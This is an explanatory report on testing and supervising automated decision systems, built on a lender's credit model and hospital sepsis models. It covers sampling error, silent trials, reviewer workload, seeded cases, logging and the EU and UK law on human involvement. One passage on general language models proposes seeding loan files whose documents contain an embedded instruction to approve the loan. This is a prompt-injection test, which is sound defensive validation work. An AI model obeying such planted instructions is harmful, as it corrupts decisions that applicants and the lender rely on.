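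Error rates are harder to estimate for small groups. If 20 of the 200 refused applicants were under 25 and two of those 20 refusals were wrong, the rate is again 10 per cent, but the margin of error is about 13 points. The formula would put the lower limit below zero, which is impossible, but a more exact method gives a range of 1 to 32 per cent. Almost none of the lender's refusals of young applicants could be wrong, or nearly a third could be. The lender can narrow this range by drawing another 180 files from that group alone. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between an error rate of 20 per cent in one group and 10 per cent in another, it needs about 200 files from each.

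The formula also fails when the readers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Instead, they can calculate the highest error rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of finding none. For 300 files, they solve (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives a rate of about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives nearly the same answer. So even if the readers find no refusals based on a stranger's debt in 300 files, the lender's 3,000 monthly refusals could still include about 30.

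These margins account only for chance in which files were sampled, and assume that the readers' judgements are correct. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 article on diagnostic software, notes that pathologists often disagree about the same sample, and suggests using a consensus of several experts or additional laboratory tests as the standard. The lender could have two officers separately review the same 50 files. If they disagree on ten of them, much of the 10 per cent error rate may reflect differences between officers.

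### A sepsis model in local tests

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals' record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Andrew Wong and colleagues, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

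The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's model achieved 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. It raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. The model was also meant to help doctors act sooner, but it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

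The gap came partly from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects to its use of billing codes to define sepsis, a definition he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Other hospitals also found that the model performed poorly. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits. The second version performed better than the first everywhere it was tested, but the results varied widely.

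| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than the intended 40 per cent of cases. The last column is as important as the AUC. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out people who had sepsis by then. The published accuracy does not apply to these patients, who made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

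The result also depends on which scores the tester counts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, as researchers commonly do, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The lower figure is more relevant to a nurse who responds to individual alerts, and the higher one to a hospital choosing whom to put on a watch list.

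More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. A hospital that did not test the model on its own patients was unlikely to notice how badly it performed there.

### Comparing groups and checking calibration

Experts comparing groups have to choose which error rate to use. Suppose a lender refuses 100 of every 1,000 older applicants and 500 of every 1,000 younger ones, and 10 per cent of the refusals in each group are wrong. The groups have the same error rate among refusals, but the lender wrongly refuses 10 of every 1,000 older applicants and 50 of every 1,000 younger ones. An expert in lending or discrimination law is better placed than a statistician to decide which comparison matters.

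The 2026 sepsis study included such an audit. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the model did disproportionately better or worse by age, sex, race or ethnicity once they accounted for how common sepsis was in each group. But their labels left out untreated patients, so the audit could have overlooked a group in which doctors often fail to treat sepsis.

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens. About 20 per cent of the borrowers it rates at 20 per cent risk should default. If 300 out of 1,000 such borrowers defaulted, the model would clearly be underestimating the risk, since the margin of error is only about 3 percentage points. The lender should repeat the check for each group, because overestimates for one group can cancel out underestimates for another. The health-risk software passed this stricter check, but only when the researchers compared its predictions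 with costs, so experts need to decide first which outcome a model should predict.

### Running the model silently

In silent running, the model processes live cases but the people making the decisions don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. When the model was run on new patients, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Old files could not have revealed this problem. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the proportion with the left or right kidney affected, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent tests.

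If the lender ran the model silently for a month, the model would recommend about 3,000 refusals without affecting anyone. Analysts could check whether the live credit records resemble the records the model was trained on. Officers would also approve some applicants whom the model recommended refusing, and the lender could learn from those borrowers' repayments whether the model was right about them, though that could take a year or more.

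Silent running can't show how officers will behave once they see the recommendations, or whether the model will save them time. It is also hard to do once staff depend on a system. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently side by side, but the hospitals needed alerts to care for patients.

Healthcare also has no formal guidance on silent trials, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that researchers have paid less attention to them than to building models or running formal clinical studies. In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidelines, says she wants silent trials to become mandatory.

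### Approval, limits and withdrawal

Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. OSFI separates a model's reviewer, who must be independent of its developers, from its approver, who has the authority to allow its use. The approver may accept known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them, and may restrict what the model does.

If the lender had decided in advance to accept at most 5 per cent wrong refusals, the model would fail, because even the bottom of the range from the 200 files is above that limit. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 5 per cent, the lender would need to find no more than four wrong refusals in 200 files. The lender could reject the model or approve it for a narrower use. For example, it could send every application with a recorded default to an officer without a recommendation from the model, which would have helped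 the nurse.

The approval should also state the conditions under which it would be withdrawn. OSFI lists repeated breaches of performance limits and excessive overrides among the reasons to retire a model, and expects institutions to keep the retired model for a while as a fallback. A fallback is important because managers will hesitate to withdraw a model if they have no other way to process 10,000 applications. There is limited evidence about what happens in practice. In medicine, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct research on how organisations monitor and retire their models.

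### What experts cannot establish

The lender can check calibration only up to a predicted risk of 40 per cent, because it refuses applicants above that level and has no repayments to compare. Nobody can tell from its records whether 60 per cent is the right figure for people like the nurse. The lender could test this by lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse. If about half of them defaulted, the margin of error would still be nearly 10 points, and some of the borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't afford. Experts who read files blind don't need repayment records, because they look only for errors they can find in a file.

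A sample small enough for officers to read is likely to miss rare faults. To show that a fault affects fewer than one refusal in 1,000, they would have to read 3,000 files without finding it, which would take 1,500 hours. They can search for such faults faster by testing the system on invented awkward cases, such as two applicants with the same name and birthday. These tests may reveal a fault but can't show how often it occurs.

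The results apply to the version the experts tested. If the provider updates the model, or the credit agency changes how it matches records to people, the error rate may change even if the lender changes nothing. In its letter accompanying the guideline, OSFI expects institutions to decide for themselves when a model that keeps learning has changed enough to count as modified.

Experts also can't confirm a provider's claims about training data that it won't disclose, such as that young borrowers were well represented or that the model never trained on the files in the lender's test. They can partly address the second problem by testing on applications that arrived after the provider finished the model. Even willing providers may be unable to help much. According to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), many AI vendors may not yet have the validation and reporting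 systems that Canadian institutions will need from them.

### What regulators of banks and medical software expect

American banks worked under guidance known as SR 11-7 for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 document on how examiners should assess credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

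The new guidance keeps many of the steps described here. Under it, banks generally validate a model before first use, compare its outputs with real outcomes and apply the same principles to models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The guidance calls for "effective challenge" by experts with the knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. But a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before validation is complete if it takes extra care. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

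Canada's guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risk. It is more specific about data, independent review, approval and retirement.

Both documents define model risk as financial harm from a model, which in practice means harm to the institution. A bank could therefore follow either document closely and still give low priority to cases like the nurse's. The Canadian guideline does somewhat more to protect her, since OSFI includes the effect on customers among the factors that can raise a model's risk rating and asks the model's owners to consider biased outcomes.

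In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI systems that count as medical devices, but authorisation doesn't mean anyone has shown that they benefit patients. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices, of which researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness. Only 2.5 per cent were linked to registered prospective trials.

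Some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress created this exemption in 2016 for software that meets four criteria. One is that the software doesn't analyse medical images. Another is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

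In January 2026, the FDA relaxed enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The next day it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. The exemption relies on clinicians to catch bad advice, but the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect that they will. Hospitals that use exempt software therefore have more reason to test it themselves.

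### When the system is a general language model

The new American banking guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, which includes language models. It leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them. The agencies plan to ask for information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Canada's guideline does not exclude them.

Suppose the lender used a general language model to read each file and write a recommendation. The provider did not build the model for lending, so the lender has to define how it will be used. The experts then have to validate the whole system, including the model version, the written instructions and the documents the model can access. Rewording an instruction can change the results, so the lender should treat any rewording as a modification and test again. It should also ask the provider to keep the tested version available and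 announce updates.

The same file may produce different recommendations each time it is run, so experts should run each file several times and record how often the answer changes. Five runs of 200 files produce 1,000 outputs but describe only 200 applicants, so if the answers mostly agree, the margin of error remains about 4 points. If the output includes an estimate of risk, such as a 30 per cent risk of default, the lender needs to check that figure against repayments like any other prediction.

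Experts should also score the decision and each factual claim in the explanation separately, because a recommendation may be correct while one of its stated reasons is invented. This makes each file slower to review. Private loan files are useful test material because the model is less likely to have been trained on them than on published exam questions or case studies. The experts should add some files in which a bank statement or letter contains an instruction to approve the loan, since a language model might follow it, whereas a conventional scoring model would ignore it.

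## How to review decisions in use and test the reviewers

The lender can use tests before deployment to estimate how many refusals are wrong, but not to identify which ones. Suppose it starts using the model and has credit officers check all 3,000 monthly refusals before the notices go out. The officers have to look for the errors one file at a time, and the lender has to test whether they catch them.

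### Reviewing one refusal

A full reading takes half an hour, which is too long for every refusal. The lender therefore allows 12 minutes and asks officers to spend most of it on the inputs that decided the result. With the nurse's file, the time might divide like this:

| Step | What the officer does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Form a provisional view | Reads her application and bank statements with the score hidden | 3 |
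| Verify the decisive inputs | Compares the name, birth date and address on the defaulted loan with hers, and her stated income with her statements | 4 |
| Look for facts the model lacked | Reads any letter she sent, and phones her if something doesn't fit | 2 |
| Apply the written rule | Checks whether the lending policy lets this default count | 1 |
| Decide and record the reason | Writes that the address and birth date on the loan are not hers | 2 |
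| Escalate if in doubt | Holds the refusal and passes the file to a senior officer | Extra |

The EDPS suggests asking reviewers for their own decision before they see the system's, if the work isn't urgent. This is difficult when a loan officer's queue contains only refusals, because he already knows what the model recommended. To hide the recommendation, the lender would have to mix in about as many approvals, which would double the work. It takes less work to hide only the score and the explanation until he has noted a provisional view. He would still know the recommendation, but he would form that view before reading a fluent argument for it.

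Changing either the nurse's income or the default would reverse the refusal, so the officer should verify both. He has to go back to the source, here the credit agency's details of the original loan, because the lender's copy contains the agency's mistake.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the UK's data protection regulator. Its draft guidance on challenges to automated decisions, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), recommends that the reviewer have all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the affected person. At the first review there is usually no such evidence, since the applicant doesn't yet know about the refusal, but the officer can phone the applicant to get it. If he asked the nurse whether she had ever lived at the address on the loan, her answer would give him a strong reason to hold the refusal.

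The written rule might be that a default counts only if the name, birth date and address all match. Without such a rule, officers may follow their own preferences, as some professionals did in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment. Officers should also record a reason for every confirmation, so that confirming isn't easier than overriding the system, as it was in the Polish job centres.

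An officer who has doubts about a refusal should not issue it until they are settled. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for a documented way to resolve disagreements, including those between a person and a system that reports high confidence. It also recommends that operators have the authority to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault.

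### What to log

If the nurse complains months later, or a regulator asks how the refusal came about, the lender needs the data as they stood on the day of the decision. A link to her credit record is not enough, because the agency may have corrected the record since. The log should also contain the model version, the threshold, the score and the explanation shown to the officer. It should identify the officer and record which documents he opened, his provisional view, his final decision, his reason and the time of each step. It should also record when the notice went out, because if the officer confirmed the refusal after that, it had already been made without him.

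Software commonly records what the system did and neglects what the officer did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures in how people and systems share the work. It proposes also recording oversight checkpoints, transfers of authority and who owned the final decision. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging tool let developers trace what its language models did. The tool recorded which customer organisation was using the system, but not which person checked the result. To record that person, the company would have had to change its login and logging software, and might have faced privacy objections.

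From 2 December 2027, Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems such as credit scoring models to record events automatically. The law describes what the logs must make traceable, but it lists minimum entries, including the people who verified a result, only for certain biometric systems (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*). A lender therefore has to draw up its own list. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding compliance gaps, checks for the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags, and treats a missing link to the model version as a fault.

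The European Commission's *Article 26* generally requires deployers to keep these logs for at least six months, while financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law requires. Six months would be too short for the lender's own purposes, because a borrower whom an officer approved against the model's recommendation may take a year or more to default.

A log can also satisfy the duty to keep records without showing that effective oversight of the decision was possible, as *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out. The entry "reviewed, no issues" shows only that the officer clicked. If he writes down the two addresses he compared, a later reader can check the comparison.

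### How many reviewers the work needs

Reviewing 3,000 refusals a month at 12 minutes each takes 600 hours, so it needs five officers with 120 review hours each. One officer with 120 hours would have 2.4 minutes per file, which is enough to read a summary but not to trace a default to its source.

Five is a minimum, because 120 hours in a month of 20 working days means six hours of review every day, and the total leaves no time for second readings or tests. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight. The ICO also asks for a manageable caseload in *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI, but neither body gives a number.

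The EU lets airport security screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Credit files vary more than suitcases, so officers can probably concentrate for longer. If the lender limited each officer to four hours of review a day, it would need eight officers.

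Reviewers with too little time tend to do the work badly and resent it. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, subject experts had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses.

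### Whom selective review leaves out

Suppose the lender pays for only one officer, who can review 600 files properly in 120 hours. The table compares ways of choosing the 600 files, assuming he works as well as the careful officers, who overturn 60 per cent of wrong refusals and 2 per cent of correct ones.

| Refusals read | Hours | Wrong refusals nobody reads | Errors left | Who is unprotected |
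|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 600 | 0 | 174 | Applicants whose errors the officers miss |
| 600 from a good filter | 120 | 100 | 188 | Applicants with errors the filter doesn't recognise |
| 600 closest to the threshold | 120 | 240 | 275 | Applicants whom the model is confidently wrong about |
| 600 at random | 120 | 240 | 275 | Four in five, whatever the error |

The third row assumes that refusals near the threshold are no more likely than others to contain an error that a reader can find, which is plausible for false records. If reviewers read only those refusals, they would miss the nurse's file, which is far from the threshold. A random sample would give it a one in five chance of being read.

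Random sampling protects few people but shows how often the system is wrong. The EDPS objects that organisations usually sample decisions after they have taken effect, when the harm may already have happened. The lender can avoid this by drawing its sample before the notices go out. It could also combine methods, for example by using the good filter to choose 500 files and picking 100 at random from the rest. That would leave about 205 errors a month instead of 188, but the lender would learn what the filter misses.

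The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, says that ad hoc spot checks are insufficient for meaningful human involvement because some decisions receive no check at all.

Reviewers can examine some outcomes more closely than others even when nobody planned it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring processes in which a manager weighs a successful candidate's score and answers but rejects a low scorer with a click. The lender's officers do the reverse and read only refusals, which leaves people who receive loans they can't afford unprotected. The EDPS recommends auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10 per cent, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

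### Adding a second reviewer

Two officers can read a file in sequence, with the second seeing the first one's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided. The EDPS notes that parallel reading keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. The lender also has to decide what happens when the officers disagree, which greatly affects the results.

The quickest arrangement is to require a second officer's approval for every override. The second officer would read only 234 files, which takes 47 hours, and would block nearly all of the 54 wrong overrides. But he would also block 72 of the 180 right ones. The lender would end up with 193 errors, compared with 174 without a second officer. Nobody would reread the confirmed refusals, which contain the 120 errors that the first officer missed.

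If both officers read everything and either could override, 155 errors would remain. Sending their disagreements, about 250 files a month, to a senior officer for a full reading would leave only 49 errors if the senior officer were always right. The second reading would add 600 hours, and the senior officer's reading about 125. The real benefit would be smaller, because officers with the same training and the same screens are likely to miss the same things.

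The EDPS recommends having more than one person independently review decisions with legal effects or a high impact, and recording how often the reviewers agree. A lender that can't do this for every refusal could have two officers review a random sample of 300, which would take 60 extra hours. If they often disagree, the written rule is probably unclear.

### Seeded cases

A second reading can't reveal an error that both officers miss. For that, the lender needs files whose correct answers it already knows.

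Airports have long tested baggage screeners with threat image projection. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. The inserted images give screeners practice, which they need because people are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear. The results also provide a detection rate for each screener. In the EU, screeners who fall below a set rate must have more training.

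*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many inserted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. The measure was reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences and not chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person.

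In the first six months, each screener had to see 93 images for a reliability of 0.7 and 159 for 0.8. By the last six months, they had to see 189 and 324. Screeners were detecting more of the images by then, so their scores bunched near the top and were harder to tell apart. The data can't show whether they had become more skilled or had just learned to recognise the images.

Screeners' scores on the inserted images predicted how well they found real objects. In 1,184 tests, the airport had people try to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79 per cent of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a smuggled item. However, screeners detected inserted images more often than real items, perhaps because some of the images look artificial. So a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that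 a screener would find 90 per cent of real threats.

The data also contained no usable record of false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. A lender should therefore plant correct refusals as well as wrong ones among the cases its reviewers check.

The lender could build the test files that contain wrong decisions from refusals it reversed on appeal, after changing the names and other identifying details. The files have to look ordinary, including a phone number that someone answers, and the lender must remove them before any notice goes out. It should also replace them before officers start to recognise them. Officers should know, as the screeners did, that they are tested this way, but not which files are tests. The main weakness is that the lender can seed only the kinds of error it already knows about. Applicants won't appeal against an error they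 never discover, so it will be missing from the test.

### Measuring the reviewers

Two teams of officers could each override 7.8 per cent of the 3,000 refusals, even if one team is careful and the other picks files at random.

| Measure | Careful | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Errors left | 174 | about 487 |
| Overrides that were right | 77% | 10% |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | 30 | about 4 |
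| Wrong refusals found by rereading 200 confirmed files | about 9 | about 20 |

The override rate doesn't distinguish between the teams, and review times might not either, because an officer can leave a file open for 12 minutes without reading it. The EDPS suggests both the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as performance indicators, but only the error detection rate measures whether officers find errors.

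The last three rows require seeded cases or blind re-review, in which a senior officer reads the full file without knowing the first officer's decision. Rereading 50 overrides would take 25 hours and would easily tell these two teams apart. Rereading 200 confirmed refusals would take another 100 hours and let the lender estimate how many errors its officers miss. The lender can then combine the two samples to work out the detection rate on real files.

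Seeded cases cost less but accumulate slowly. If the lender seeded errors at the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, an officer with 600 files a month would see about 17 a month, or about 50 in three months. If he caught 30 of the 50, his detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That margin is too wide to justify disciplining him or giving him a bonus. Combined results for all five officers, based on 250 seeded errors, would have a margin of about 6 points, which is precise enough to detect a fall in the team's rate from 60 to 50 per cent between one quarter and the next.

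Blind re-review of overrides gives a better estimate of the false override rate than seeded cases do, for the same effort. An officer who left all 50 seeded correct refusals alone could still wrongly override nearly 6 per cent of correct refusals. That is close to the 6.7 per cent at which review stops being useful if reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors.

The EDPS also recommends periodically testing how well operators decide without the system. The lender could give each officer some files that the model hasn't scored, which might reveal whether officers are losing the skill to judge applications by themselves.

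### Noticing drift

A model drifts when its performance changes because the applicants, the data or the economy have changed since it was trained. Changes in the inputs show up much sooner than changes in repayments. With 10,000 applications a month, chance alone would rarely move the share with a recorded default by more than one percentage point, so a rise from 12 to 15 per cent in a month is probably a real change. But reviewers who check a monthly sample of 100 refusals could easily miss a rise in the error rate from 10 to 15 per cent.

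The inputs may have changed because of a recession, or because the credit agency started to match records by name alone. An officer could probably tell which by tracing 20 of the recorded defaults to the original loans. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed framework for monitoring AI systems, combines weekly logs of changes in the inputs with monthly validation by experts. That schedule would be sensible for the lender too.

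The lender can also run the same 200 old files through the model every month. If any scores change, someone has altered the model or its settings. This test would not detect a change in the applicants, because the files stay the same.

### From findings to changes

The reasons officers record for overrides can show what needs repair. If half of the correct overrides concern someone else's defaults matched to the applicant by mistake, the lender should have the record matching fixed. Retraining the model would do little for the nurse, since a real default does make non-payment more likely. Retraining makes sense if the model's estimates no longer match repayments because applicants have changed. Sometimes it is enough to recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its estimated risks without rebuilding it. The Federal Reserve lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses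 when a model's errors persistently exceed the bank's own limits.

The lender should retrain the model only on officers' overrides that a second reader has confirmed, because 54 of the careful team's 234 overrides were mistakes. The ICO warns that reviewers can introduce errors into a system's future decisions when it is retrained on their overrides.

If the risk estimates are accurate but the lender is refusing too many or too few people, it should change the threshold. Raising it from 40 to 45 per cent would help an applicant with an estimated risk of 42 per cent, but not the nurse, whose estimated risk is 60 per cent. After changing the threshold, the lender should check whether its seeded cases and the officers' training still fit the system. If officers still have to intervene frequently, the lender should fix the system rather than add officers. The EDPS regards the need for frequent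 intervention as a sign of deficient design, and advises against using such a system until someone has dealt with the risks.

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. Suspension is realistic only if there is another way to do the work. The ICO suggests arranging a fallback in advance and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the fault. If the lender's officers had to read all 10,000 applications in full, they would need 5,000 hours a month, which is the work of 42 people. If the lender suspended the model only for the 1,500 applications with a recorded default, including the nurse's, they would need 750 hours.

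## When human involvement counts in law

Suppose the lender keeps using its model and, to save money, asks one credit officer with 120 hours a month to confirm all 3,000 refusals. He has 2.4 minutes for each, enough to read a summary of the file. The legal effect of his signature depends on the purpose his review serves in law. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by LOTI, a London public-sector technology office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two roles for human review. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also a legal duty in its own right.

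One person can fill both roles, but only the first can reduce the lender's obligations, by taking the refusals outside the special rules on automated decisions. The lender must provide the oversight in the second role whatever else it does.

### What a lender gains by adding a person

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with that person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must also offer safeguards such as human intervention. The person is also entitled to information about the logic involved.

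A refused loan plainly has a significant effect, so the lender can't do much about that condition, but it can involve an officer so that its decisions aren't based "solely" on automated processing. If a court accepts that the officer makes the decisions, none of the 3,000 applicants has rights under Article 22, and the lender has paid for 120 hours of work instead of the 600 that a proper review would take.

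Applicants can end up worse off with such an officer than with no officer. Without him, the nurse could insist that a person reconsider her refusal, but the lender can now answer that a person already has, even though he never opened her credit record. She would still have the GDPR's general rights to see her data and correct mistakes, but she would first have to suspect a mistake.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposed text, a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Data protection authorities have read the exception more narrowly, and doubt that automation is "necessary" when a less intrusive method would work. The change would give lenders less reason to use token reviewers, since they could automate openly and offer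 the safeguards, but it would also remove a reason to employ real ones. Article 22 still restricted these decisions in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

### When the score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case, decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman identified as OQ. A company refused her a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and a German court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

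The CJEU considered each of the three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's profiling was automated. As for the effect on OQ, the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that the score is itself the decision when the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise, applicants might get no explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank might lack the information even if it had the duty. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

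Article 22 therefore still applies to the agency if a loan officer at the bank nearly always follows its score. The court didn't say what percentage counts as "almost all". The lender's careful officers and its passive ones both confirm more than 90 per cent of the model's refusals, so a judge who saw only these rates might decide that both teams draw strongly on the model.

The judgment applies less directly to the nurse's lender. Her credit agency supplied a record of a default, and the lender calculated the score itself, so one company holds the information and makes the decision. But the CJEU's concern that organisations could escape Article 22 by calling a score mere preparation seems just as relevant when the same company calculates the score and signs off the decision.

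### Uber, Ola and reviews that were only symbolic

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola brought a similar question to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, about the people who were supposed to have checked the software. The court decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. In one, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income. Uber considered the deactivations final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

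Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, and the lower court accepted this. But the appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" and so treated the decisions as solely automated, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The drivers' claims also went beyond dismissals, with Ola drivers seeking information about a fraud probability score, an earning profile and how the company allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator.

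The two Dutch courts disagreed about the same reviews, which suggests that such cases depend heavily on evidence of what the reviewers did. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the lender must be able to show what the officer examined in the nurse's file, not just that he confirmed the refusal.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly 825 million euros over later findings about deactivations. The French authority, CNIL, which had received the original complaint, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human intervened when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or blocked them temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. This case was easier than the 2023 one because the Dutch authority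 didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough. It also shows that a temporary block can be significant, because a driver earns nothing from the app while it lasts.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Under the new text in *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent provision for law enforcement, now uses the same test.

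The articles also reverse the default. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A British lender may now automate its refusals in most circumstances, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. In return, it must tell applicants about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the rules don't apply to decisions made before February.

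Article 22D lets a government minister declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to decide whether reviews as short as the officer's count.

The ICO's March 2026 draft guidance sets out five criteria for human involvement. The person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. The criteria apply to every decision. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement because it happens long before anyone applies. Typing in the data doesn't count either.

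In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement. In another, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer objects. This doesn't count, because the person reviews the decision only after it has been made. The ICO calls this later review human "intervention" and distinguishes it from involvement. Offering an appeal is one of the safeguards for automated decisions, so it can't be a reason to treat those decisions as human ones.

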